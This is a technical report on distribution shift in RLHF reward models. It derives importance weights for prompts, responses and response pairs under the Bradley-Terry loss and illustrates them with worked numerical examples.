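# Prompt, response and pair distribution shift in reward models trained on comparisons

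## How a reward model learns from comparisons, and what can change afterwards

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a given prompt. Developers of chatbots and other language models fit it to human choices between two responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model keeps changing after people make their choices, so the reward model ends up scoring responses unlike the ones they compared, often to prompts they never saw. The standard statistical remedy for data from the wrong population is to give more weight to examples that resemble the right population. How to apply this to comparisons is less obvious, because each example contains a prompt and two responses, any of which can change.

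### Collecting the comparisons

A language model takes a prompt, $x$, and generates a response, $y$, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one. The product of the drawn tokens' probabilities is the probability of the whole response, $\pi(y\mid x)$. Here, a policy (a term from reinforcement learning) means a language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

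*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) set a pattern that later work followed. The task was to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The researchers took a model pretrained to predict text and fine-tuned it on summaries the posters had written (supervised fine-tuning). For each post they then gathered summaries from several sources, including the supervised model, the latest version of their policy, the poster and various baselines. Hired labelers compared these two at a time and picked the better one. The public dataset holds more than 64,000 such comparisons. Even with detailed instructions and regular feedback, the labelers agreed with the researchers on only 77% of a subset of tasks, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%, so a single label is noisy evidence.

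One reason to collect comparisons is that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

The reference policy is the model whose responses the labelers compared, usually the supervised fine-tuned model. The current policy is the model at a given point during reinforcement learning.

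### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

The Bradley-Terry model is the usual way to turn choices into scores. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to a 1928 paper by Zermelo on chess and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Each item $i$ has a positive strength $s_i$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $s_i/(s_i+s_j)$. The log-odds of a win therefore equal the difference between the two log-strengths, and odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If people favour A over B by 2 to 1 and B over C by 3 to 1, the model implies that they favour A over C by 6 to 1.

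That assumption lets the model predict the results of comparisons nobody made. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, analyzes a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons, in which versions 3 and 4 were never compared with each other. The fitted strengths are 0.229 for version 3 and 0.143 for version 4, so the model predicts that tasters would prefer version 3 about 62% of the time. A reward model makes the same sort of prediction about responses no labeler has seen.

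For language models, a neural network replaces the table of strengths. Developers typically remove the last layer of a pretrained language model and put in one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. The probability that a labeler prefers $y$ to $y'$ is then

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the labeler preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$. This is the Bradley-Terry loss, and training adjusts the network parameters to minimize its average over all comparisons. When one response scores 1 higher than the other, the model predicts a 73% chance that the labeler prefers it. The loss is then 0.31 if the labeler did prefer it and 1.31 if not. When the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69 whichever response the labeler preferred.

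### What the comparisons leave open

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so scores of 4 and 3 fit the data as well as scores of 104 and 103. The added constant can also differ between prompts. Because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, a developer could add 100 to the scores of all responses to one prompt and subtract 7 from the scores of all responses to another without changing the loss.

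In Bradley's account of paired comparisons, estimating strengths on a common scale requires a connected set of comparisons, meaning that the items can't be split into two groups with no comparisons between them. Labelers in RLHF always compare two responses to the same prompt, so responses to different prompts are never connected. If a response to one prompt scores 3 and a response to another scores 1, the scores are no evidence about which response is better. The network still outputs a number for each response, but the overall level of its scores for any one prompt comes from the network's structure and starting point. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their finished scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. This moves every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the differences in level between prompts.

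The missing constants do little harm in the next stage, reinforcement learning. There the developer adjusts the policy to raise its scores, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The average of the logarithm over the current policy's responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. With $\beta = 0.05$, a response that is a thousand times as probable as under the reference policy loses about 0.35 of a point. Liu and colleagues show that the best policy for this objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves this policy unchanged,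 because it multiplies all these terms by the same factor, which cancels when they are scaled to sum to one.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs near those in the reward model's training data, so they already expected problems further away. The penalty slows the drift but doesn't stop it, and the score can keep rising while the quality people perceive stalls or falls. Researchers call this failure overoptimization. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats it as a problem of mismatched data.

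### Three factors in the training distribution

To see where a mismatch can arise, take one training example: a prompt $x$, two responses $y$ and $y'$, and a label $\ell$ recording which one the labeler preferred. Its probability splits into three factors:

$$P(x,y,y',\ell) = p(x)\; q(y,y'\mid x)\; P(\ell\mid x,y,y').$$

The prompt probability $p(x)$ is how often the prompt comes up. The pair distribution $q(y,y'\mid x)$ is how often labelers see the responses $y$ and $y'$ side by side for that prompt. The label probability is the chance that they prefer one to the other. Ackermann and colleagues write the pair distribution as $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)$, which is correct when the developer samples both responses independently from the reference policy. It does not describe the Reddit data, where a pair could contain a model's summary and the poster's own.

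Prompts can change even within a single project. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model for following instructions. Its reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts, some from customers of OpenAI's programming interface and some written by the labelers. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts, all from customers. Stiennon and colleagues tested a larger shift, from Reddit posts to news articles, and their policy still wrote summaries nearly as good as the human references without any training on news. This is encouraging evidence about the policy, but the reward model could still rank news summaries badly, because its errors on news would not affect a policy that had finished training on Reddit.

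The change in the policy is the only one developers can't avoid, because the purpose of reinforcement learning is to change the policy. Developers can collect new comparisons during training, and Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but most of their comparisons still came from supervised policies.

The pairing rule can change while every policy stays fixed. Suppose one policy always writes short answers and another always writes long ones. A developer could make equal numbers of short-short and long-long pairs, or could pair each short answer with a long one. Half the responses are short under both rules, so counting single responses would not reveal the change. Only the mixed pairs contain direct evidence of whether people prefer short or long answers.

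The annotators can also change, and the label probability can change with them. In an example Bradley retells from his 1952 paper with Terry, two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets. Each judge made ten comparisons involving the first diet, and one preferred it once, the other seven times. The diet's estimated strength is 0.05 from the first judge's choices, 0.53 from the second's and 0.25 from both pooled, so the pooled figure matches neither judge's preferences. Large labeling projects have milder versions of the same problem. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the score gap by a reliability parameter for each annotator. A gap of 1 gives a 73% preference at reliability 1 and 55% at reliability 0.2. In a preliminary test by Ouyang and colleagues, labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as those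 who had, which suggests that a change of annotators need not have a large effect.

### Covariate shift and importance weighting

*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) defines covariate shift as the case where inputs (covariates) occur with different frequencies in training and in use, while the rule that produces the output from the input stays the same. For a reward model, the input is the prompt together with both responses, and the output is the label. New prompts, a changed policy and a new pairing rule are all covariate shift if people would still judge any given pair as before. If new annotators have different tastes, the change is not covariate shift, and weights that depend only on prompts and responses cannot correct for it.

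The usual correction for covariate shift is importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each training example by a density ratio. This ratio is the probability of the example's input in the target population divided by its probability in the training data. In expectation, the weighted average loss over the training data equals the average loss over the target population.

Suppose 8 out of 10 training comparisons concern summaries and 2 concern computer code, while in use 40% of prompts will ask for summaries and 60% for code. Say the average loss is 0.2 on summaries and 0.9 on code. The plain training average is (8 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.9)/10 = 0.34, but the loss in use will be 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.62. To correct for this, each comparison can be weighted by its prompt type's share in use divided by its share in training, which gives 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for a summary and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for code.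 The weighted training average is then (8 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 2 × 3 × 0.9)/10 = 0.62, which matches the loss in use. However, most of that total now comes from the two code comparisons, so the estimate depends heavily on them.

Weighting the training comparisons works only if they cover the kinds of prompts and responses the reward model will later score. If no comparison concerned code, for example, no choice of weights could fill that gap. Ackermann and colleagues note that this condition is formally easy to meet for responses, because a language model gives every possible response some positive probability. There is no such guarantee for prompts.

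### When a weight changes the answer

An unbiased average is useful only if minimising it leads to a different model. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows that, with enough data, the density ratio is the best weight when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the truth exactly. When some setting does, unweighted fitting is best, because it already finds that setting and weights only add noise.

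A straight line fitted to the curve $y = x^2$ makes the point. If the training inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is $y = x - 1/6$. If they spread evenly between 1 and 2, it is $y = 3x - 13/6$. At $x = 2$, where the true value is 4, the first line gives 1.83 and the second 3.83. Neither fit contains a mistake; each is the best line for the inputs it had. Had the model class included quadratics, both samples would have led to the same curve. (Weights could not turn one of these samples into the other, because the two ranges do not overlap.)

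For moderate samples, Shimodaira found that the best weight lies between the full ratio and no reweighting. Statisticians still use his method of raising the ratio to a power between 0 and 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) includes an example in which an intermediate power gives the best predictions. With a power of one half, the weight of 3 on the code comparisons above would shrink to about 1.7.

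It is less clear whether this matters for a large neural network. A very flexible model can come close to the truth everywhere, and then the input distribution hardly affects what it learns. Gogolashvili and colleagues cite experiments by Byrd and Lipton in which weighting the training examples influenced a deep network early in training and then lost its effect. Gogolashvili and colleagues' own theory covers kernel methods, a family that includes very flexible models, and finds that weighting still matters for them if the truth lies outside what the model class can represent. Ackermann and colleagues assume that human preferences generally do lie outside what a reward model can represent, and they propose weighting the comparisons for that reason. The assumption is plausible, since a single score per response cannot reproduce the preferences of two judges who disagree about pork, but the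 size of the error in practice has to be measured.

If the distribution shift is large enough to matter, the developer must decide whether to multiply the Bradley-Terry loss by the probability ratio of the prompt, of each response, or of the two responses as a pair. The loss depends only on the gap between two responses' scores, while a language model gives probabilities for one response at a time. The choice matters only if these ratios lead to different scores and, after training on those scores, to a different policy.

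## Deriving the weight for a prompt, a response and a pair

The probability of a training example is the product of a prompt factor, a pair factor and a label factor, so its density ratio is a product of three ratios. Let $p$, $q$ and $P$ be the factors in the training data, and let $p^*$, $q^*$ and $P^*$ be the same factors in the target population, where the developer will use the reward model. The average loss in the target population is a sum over all possible examples of the target probability times the loss. Multiplying and dividing each term by the example's training probability turns this sum into an average over the training data, in which each loss has the weight

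$$W = \frac{p^*(x)}{p(x)}\cdot\frac{q^*(y,y'\mid x)}{q(y,y'\mid x)}\cdot\frac{P^*(\ell\mid x,y,y')}{P(\ell\mid x,y,y')}.$$

A factor that is the same in both populations has a ratio of 1, so the right weight depends only on the factors that have changed.

### Why the label factor cancels

If people would judge every pair the same way in both populations, $P^*$ equals $P$ for every label. The last ratio is then 1, and the weight depends only on the prompt and the responses. *Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting* (2021) gives the same result for covariate shift in general, where the weight depends only on the inputs and their distributions. A developer can therefore compute the weight of a comparison without knowing which response won or having any labels from the target population.

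Weighting each comparison by the probability ratio of its winning response can distort the preferences that the reward model learns. Suppose labelers compared a long answer with a short one 100 times and preferred the long one 60 times. Suppose also that the policy has changed, so that long answers are now 1.8 times as frequent as before and short answers 0.2 times as frequent. The 60 wins for the long answer would get a total weight of 108, and the 40 wins for the short answer a total of 8. The reward model would then learn from data in which long answers win 93% of the time, although nobody's preferences have changed. A weight that depends only on the pair is the same for all 100 comparisons, so it keeps the proportion at 60%.

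The label factor does not cancel if the annotators or their instructions change. Suppose new instructions stress brevity, and annotators who follow them prefer the long answer 30% of the time instead of 60%. The correct label ratio is then 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for comparisons that the long answer won and 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 for those that the short answer won. These weights would work, but to compute them the developer must already know the preferences that the reward model is meant to learn.

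The problem is worse when labels contain no randomness. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, a gold reward model (a stronger reward model that stands in for human judges) always picks the response it scores higher, so every label probability is 0 or 1. If another judge disagreed about a pair, the recorded label would get a weight of 0, and the opposite label could not be given any weight because it would not be in the data.

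### New prompts

When only the prompts change, the weight is $p^*(x)/p(x)$, as with the weights of 0.5 for summaries and 3 for code in the earlier example. The two responses in a comparison share a prompt, so the weight applies once per comparison, not once per response. The pair factor cancels only if the reference policy would still write the responses to the new prompts and the developer would still pair them in the same way.

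Prompt ratios are harder to compute than response ratios. A language model gives the probability of a response to a given prompt, but there is no comparable formula for how often users will send that prompt. One solution is to train a classifier to distinguish prompts in the training data from a sample of prompts in the target population. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives a prompt probability $c$ of coming from the target population, the estimated ratio is $c/(1-c)$. In the earlier example, code made up 20% of training prompts and 60% of target prompts, so an ideal classifier would give a code prompt $c = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75$, and the ratio would be 3. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) proves that a classifier with a nearly optimal loss gives ratios that can serve as importance weights after appropriate truncation.

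In *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026) reweight prompts when training the policy, not in a preference loss. They train on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers.

### Two responses from the current policy

For a single response, the density ratio is

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy. To compute it, a developer runs both models on the stored response, adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens under each model, and exponentiates the difference. If a response has 40 tokens and each is 5% more probable under the current policy, $w(y)$ is $1.05^{40}$, or about 7.

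Suppose the developer wants the reward model to be accurate on independent pairs from the current policy, and the training data consist of independent pairs from the reference policy. The pair ratio is then the product of two response ratios, $w(y)\,w(y')$. Ackermann and colleagues derive this in their equation 5. In this report's notation, with $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser, it reads

$$\frac{p(x)\,\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}{p(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)} = w(y_w)\,w(y_l).$$

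The preference term cancels because the same people would judge the same two responses. The prompt term cancels because Ackermann and colleagues assume that prompts come from one distribution throughout. (The developer could have sampled the winner before or after the loser, which doubles the probability above and below the line and also cancels.)

The assumption about prompts would not hold for InstructGPT, whose reward model and policy trained on different mixes of prompts. If the prompts and the policy both change, the weight is the prompt ratio times the pair ratio. A comparison about code with a prompt ratio of 3 and a ratio of 1.8 for each response would have a weight of 3 × 1.8 × 1.8 = 9.72.

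### One response from each policy

A developer may instead want the reward model to be accurate on mixed pairs, which contain one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy. Mixed pairs have their own role in reinforcement learning, but their weight follows from the same derivation. If the order of the two responses is random, each policy is equally likely to have written $y$, so the target probability is

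$$q^*(y,y'\mid x) = \tfrac12\,\pi(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x) + \tfrac12\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\pi(y'\mid x).$$

Dividing by the training probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)$ gives the weight

$$\frac{w(y)+w(y')}{2}.$$

The two response ratios now add where they multiplied before, because only one of the responses comes from a policy that has changed.

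Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, derive a version of the weight for pairs in a fixed order. They study best-of-N sampling, in which a developer draws $N$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. They use old comparisons to estimate how often the kept response would beat an opponent's response. If the opponent is the policy that generated the second response in those comparisons, the second response's probability is the same in the target and training distributions. It therefore cancels, and the weight is the first response's ratio, $w(y)$.

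The weights for fixed and random order give the same average loss when the two responses in each training pair are independent draws from one policy. The responses are then interchangeable and the Bradley-Terry loss does not depend on their order, so the developer can treat either one as the current policy's response. Averaging over the two choices gives $(w(y)+w(y'))/2$. The choice must not depend on the label, or the developer would again be weighting by the winner.

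For best-of-N with negligible ties, $w(y) = N F^{N-1}$, where $F$ is the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score lower than $y$. With $N = 4$, $w(y)$ is about 2.9 for a response that outscores 90% of the reference responses and 0.5 for a response at the median. It can never exceed $N$. The developer can estimate $F$ by sampling responses from the reference policy and counting how many score lower than $y$. This also works for models whose owners sell access to outputs but do not reveal probabilities.

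### A worked example

Suppose the reference policy writes long answers 50% of the time and the current policy writes them 90% of the time. Suppose also that, once we know whether an answer is long or short, both policies give it the same probability. The response ratio is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for a long answer and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for a short one.

When two answers are drawn independently from the reference policy, both are long a quarter of the time, both are short a quarter of the time, and one is long and the other short half the time. The table lists the weight for each type of pair and its share of the total weight.

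| Pair | Share of training data | Weight if both come from the current policy | Resulting share | Weight for a mixed pair | Resulting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two long answers | 25% | 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24 | 81% | (1.8 + 1.8)/2 = 1.8 | 45% |
| One long, one short | 50% | 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 | 18% | (1.8 + 0.2)/2 = 1.0 | 50% |
| Two short answers | 25% | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 1% | (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2 | 5% |

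The shares match what direct sampling would produce. Two answers drawn from the current policy are both long with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A mixed pair has two long answers with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

The choice of weight determines how much pairs with one long and one short response count, and only these pairs are direct evidence about whether people prefer long responses. The weight for two current responses cuts their share from 50% to 18%, while the weight for one current and one old response leaves it at 50%. Both weights use the same two response ratios, 1.8 and 0.2, so to choose between them the developer has to know how far the policy has moved and also decide which pairs the reward model should be accurate on.

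The weight has to divide by the reference policy's probabilities because these can differ between responses. Ackermann and colleagues compare their weight with that of Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), a 2024 method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. WPO multiplies the loss by $\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)$ and does not divide by the reference probabilities. They point out that this is a correct reweighting, up to a constant, only if the reference policy gives every response the same probability. The example meets this condition because its reference policy treats long and short answers equally. The WPO weights are 0.81, 0.09 and 0.01, a quarter of the correct ones, and a constant factor does not change which scores minimize the loss.

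Suppose the reference policy had written long answers 80% of the time. Its data would contain 64% long-long pairs, 32% mixed pairs and 4% short-short pairs. The same WPO weights would raise the share of long-long pairs to 95% and cut the share of mixed pairs to 5%. The correct shares are still 81% and 18%, because the current policy has not changed. Leaving out the denominator counts the reference policy's preference for long answers a second time. Ackermann and colleagues accept the WPO weight as a reasonable heuristic when nobody has access to the policy that wrote the responses.

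### When response ratios are not enough

The formulas $w(y)\,w(y')$ and $(w(y)+w(y'))/2$ both assume that the two responses in each training pair were drawn independently from the reference policy. For any other pairing rule, the weight is the ratio of joint pair probabilities, $q^*(y,y'\mid x)/q(y,y'\mid x)$. Schweisthal and colleagues require the pair probability in the old comparisons to factorize into one probability for each response. If it does not, the ratio generally depends on the full joint distribution of the two responses, and samples of single responses from each policy are not enough to recover it.

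The condition can fail even if a developer draws every response independently. Preference pairs may come from several sources, including saved versions of a model from different points in training, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes about comparisons for image generators and similar models. Suppose half the comparisons are between two responses from an early version that writes long answers 10% of the time, and half are between two responses from a later version that writes them 90% of the time. Long answers make up half of all responses, as in the worked example. But most pairs now match in length:

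- 41% contain two long answers (the average of 0.01 and 0.81).
- 18% contain one long and one short answer.
- 41% contain two short answers.

Suppose the target is again two responses from a current policy that writes long answers 90% of the time. A developer who looks only at single responses would find that half of them are long, compute the ratios 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for long answers and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for short ones, and multiply these to get weights of 3.24 for two long answers, 0.36 for one of each and 0.04 for two short ones. Pairs with one long and one short answer would then get only 5% of the total weight instead of 18%. The correct weights, in the same order, are 0.81/0.41 = 1.98, 0.18/0.18 = 1 and 0.01/0.41 = 0.02.

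Averaging the weights over the training distribution would reveal this mistake. Correct weights average 1, because the target probabilities add up to 1. The wrong weights average 0.41 × 3.24 + 0.18 × 0.36 + 0.41 × 0.04 = 1.41. This check can miss other mistakes, since a wrong set of weights may also average 1.

A pair probability that doesn't factorize can still be easy to calculate. In the example, a developer who knows that half the pairs came from each version can multiply two response probabilities for each version and average the products. The same method covers training data made of mixed pairs in random order. If the target is two responses from the current policy, the weight is

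$$\frac{w(y)\,w(y')}{\tfrac12\big(w(y)+w(y')\big)},$$

which is the harmonic mean of the two response ratios. With ratios of 1.8 and 0.2, it is 1.8 for two long answers, 0.36 for one of each and 0.2 for two short ones.

*PILAF* (2025), a method for choosing which responses to show labelers, has a pairing rule that depends on the reward scores themselves. Some of its pairs are two ordinary draws from the policy. In the others, one response comes from a version of the policy tilted towards high scores and one from a version tilted towards low scores. For a given prompt, the probability of a pair is proportional to

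$$\pi(y\mid x)\,\pi(y'\mid x)\,\big(1 + e^{\,r(x,y)-r(x,y')}\big),$$

averaged over the two orders. The exponential contains the gap between the scores, so no product of one term for $y$ and one for $y'$ can reproduce it. The last factor averages 2 when the scores are equal and about 4.8 when they differ by 2, so PILAF oversamples pairs with a large gap by a factor of 2.4. To turn such data into ordinary independent pairs, a developer would divide by this factor. The constant of proportionality differs between prompts, so a developer who left it out would also reweight the prompts by accident.

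Sometimes no formula for the pair probability exists. Ackermann and colleagues list as a limitation that their method needs the reference policy's probability for every response in the training data. In the Reddit summaries, the posters wrote some of the responses. A language model can assign a probability to a human-written summary, but that is the probability that the model would write it, not that the poster would. In this case a developer could use the classifier method on whole pairs, by sampling responses from the current policy, pairing them according to the target rule and training a classifier to tell the new pairs from the old ones. The new pairs need no labels, because the label factor cancels. The classifier has to take both responses as input together, because scoring them separately would miss the pairing rule.

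### Examples with no finite weight

Dividing by a training probability works only if that probability isn't zero. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses the general form of this condition, which requires that any set of examples with zero probability in the training distribution also has zero probability in the target distribution. The target distribution's support (its set of possible outcomes) must therefore lie inside the training distribution's support. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) makes the same assumption about policies so that importance-weighted estimates are unbiased.

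Language models meet this condition for responses because their last step, the softmax function, exponentiates a score for each possible token and divides each result by the total. Exponentials are always positive, so no response has zero probability. But if a developer sampled the reference responses with a rule that discards unlikely tokens, any response containing a discarded token had zero probability of entering the data.

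Positive probability makes $w(y)$ finite but doesn't bound it. In best-of-N sampling, by contrast, the ratio is at most $N$. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) is about estimating ratios with no upper limit. Large ratios make the weighted average noisy. A positive probability also doesn't mean that the response is in the data. Ackermann and colleagues generated 278,496 pairs, or about 557,000 responses. If their reference policy had answered in verse once in ten million responses, the data would most likely contain no verse. If the current policy answered in verse 30% of the time, the ratio for those answers would be finite, at 3 million, but no training example would have that weight. The pairs in the data would have ordinary weights, but these would average about 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, since only 49% of the current policy's pairs contain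 no verse.

Prompts have no equivalent of the softmax to keep their probabilities above zero. If the training data contain no prompts about code and the developer expects some in use, then $p(x)$ is zero for code, and the ratio is a positive number divided by zero. The developer would never see this infinite weight in a training run, because weights are computed only for examples in the data. Suppose every training comparison is about summaries, and in use 40% of prompts will ask for summaries and 60% for code. Each comparison then gets a weight of 0.4/1 = 0.4. With the earlier losses of 0.2 on summaries and 0.9 on code, the weighted training loss is 0.08, while the loss in use will be 0.62. The difference of 0.54 comes from code. Scaling the weights up to average 1 would hide the problem, because every comparison would then have a weight of 1, as if no shift had occurred.

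A pair can lack support in the training data even when each of its responses has it. If a developer always pairs answers of the same length, long and short answers both have finite response ratios, but a pair with one of each has zero training probability. No weighting of these data can represent a target population that includes such pairs.

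## What the Bradley-Terry loss learns under each kind of shift

Whether importance weighting changes the scores a reward model learns depends on whether the model can reproduce people's preferences exactly and, if it can't, on which pairs of responses people compared.

### When the reward model can reproduce people's preferences

Suppose people prefer one response to another 60% of the time. A reward model that predicts 60% has an average Bradley-Terry loss of 0.673 on that pair. Predicting 50% gives 0.693, and predicting 70% gives 0.696. On any pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted percentage equals the true one.

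If the reward model is well specified, some setting of its parameters predicts the true preference percentage for every pair, and that setting has the lowest possible loss on each pair. It therefore still minimizes the total when each pair's loss is multiplied by a positive weight, whether that weight is the correct density ratio, an incorrect one or a random number. With enough data, the developer would get the same scores with any of these weights, in line with Shimodaira's general result for well-specified models.

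In the earlier example with odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C, the fitted scores are log 6 = 1.79 for A, log 3 = 1.10 for B and 0 for C. They stay the same if the developer gives comparisons of A with B a hundred times the weight of the others, or if labelers never compare A with C.

This result holds only if the weight does not depend on the label and the comparisons with nonzero weight connect all the responses. If every comparison involving C gets a weight of zero, nothing links C to A and B. Butler and Whelan (2000) show in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that C's estimated probability of beating A is then arbitrary, because every value from 0 to 1 fits the data equally well. More data of the same kind doesn't help, as Bong and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*.

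Even if the comparisons in a finite dataset connect all the responses, the loss may not have a minimum at finite scores. For example, if A won all its comparisons, the loss would keep falling as A's score rose. Ford proved in 1957 that finite scores minimize the loss only if, for every way of splitting the responses into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Positive weights don't affect this condition because they don't change who won, but discarding comparisons with very small weights could break it.

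### Predicted and actual win rates

Now suppose that no set of scores reproduces the preferences, but that the reward model still has a separate, freely adjustable score for every response. For a given prompt, let $m(y,y')$ be the total weight of the comparisons between $y$ and $y'$, meaning how often they occur times their importance weight. If the developer raises $r(y)$ slightly, the loss changes at the rate

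$$\sum_{y'} m(y,y')\,\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) - P(y\succ y')\big].$$

At the minimum this rate is zero for every response, so

$$\sum_{y'} m(y,y')\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) = \sum_{y'} m(y,y')\,P(y\succ y').$$

Dividing both sides by the total weight of $y$'s comparisons turns them into win rates, so each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, must equal its actual win rate against those opponents.

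A fitted Bradley-Terry model gives each item as many expected wins as it actually had, a condition statisticians have long known from sports and taste tests. Butler and Whelan credit Fienberg with showing this in 1979. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove it for responses drawn independently from one policy. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, extend it to a fit that penalizes large scores. In their version, the actual win rate equals the predicted one plus the response's score times a small constant, so the fit slightly underestimates the win rates of responses with positive scores.

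The condition constrains only averages, so a reward model can overestimate a response's chances against one opponent and underestimate them against another, as long as the errors cancel. Importance weights change how much each opponent counts, which can change how the errors cancel.

If each response to each prompt has its own score, weighting prompts doesn't change the scores that minimize the Bradley-Terry loss, even when no scores can reproduce the preferences. A prompt weight multiplies every $m(y,y')$ for that prompt by the same number, which cancels from both sides of the condition for the minimum. Prompt weights matter only when prompts share parameters, as they do in a neural network.

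Suppose a reward model has a single parameter for how much better a long answer is than a short one, whatever the prompt, and people prefer the long answer 40% of the time for summaries and 80% of the time for code. With the earlier training mix of 80% summaries and 20% code, the fitted preference for long answers is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 80% = 48%. Weighting the prompts to match the earlier target of 60% code raises it to 64%, which reduces the error on code from 32 percentage points to 16 but increases the error on summaries from 8 to 24. A model with separate length preferences for summaries and code would learn 40% and 80% with or without weights.

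Weights built from response ratios change the mix of opponents each response is compared with. For two responses from the current policy, the weight is $w(y)\,w(y')$. The factor $w(y)$ is the same for every opponent of $y$, so it cancels in the condition that determines $y$'s score. That score therefore depends on how $y$ fares against responses from the current policy, and $w(y)$ affects only the scores of other responses. For mixed pairs, the weight is the average of the two ratios. Here $w(y)$ does not cancel, because it determines what share of $y$'s weighted comparisons are against responses from the reference policy.

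### Preferences that run in a circle

The choice of opponents has its largest effect when preferences form a cycle. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, but prefer A to C only 40% of the time. No scores can reproduce these preferences, because any scores that put A above B and B above C also put A above C. The table shows the fitted scores for different sets of comparisons, shifted so that the middle response scores 0.

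| Pairs that labelers compared | Fitted scores | Prediction for the pair left out | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B, B with C | A 0.85, B 0, C −0.85 | A beats C 84% of the time | 40% |
| A with B, A with C | C 0.41, A 0, B −0.85 | B beats C 22% of the time | 70% |
| B with C, A with C | B 0.85, C 0, A −0.41 | A beats B 22% of the time | 70% |
| All three, equally often | A 0.13, B 0, C −0.13 | None left out | |

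When labelers compare only two of the three pairs, the fit reproduces both percentages exactly. All of the error is on the third pair, so the training loss doesn't show it. Each response ranks first in one of the top three rows, although the labelers' preferences are the same in all of them. When labelers compare all three pairs equally often, A wins 55% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 45%, and the scores follow this order with much smaller gaps.

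Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each labeler's preferences are consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people who each rank three responses from best to worst. One ranks them 3, 1, 2, another 2, 3, 1 and the last 1, 2, 3. Two of the three people prefer response 1 to response 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1.

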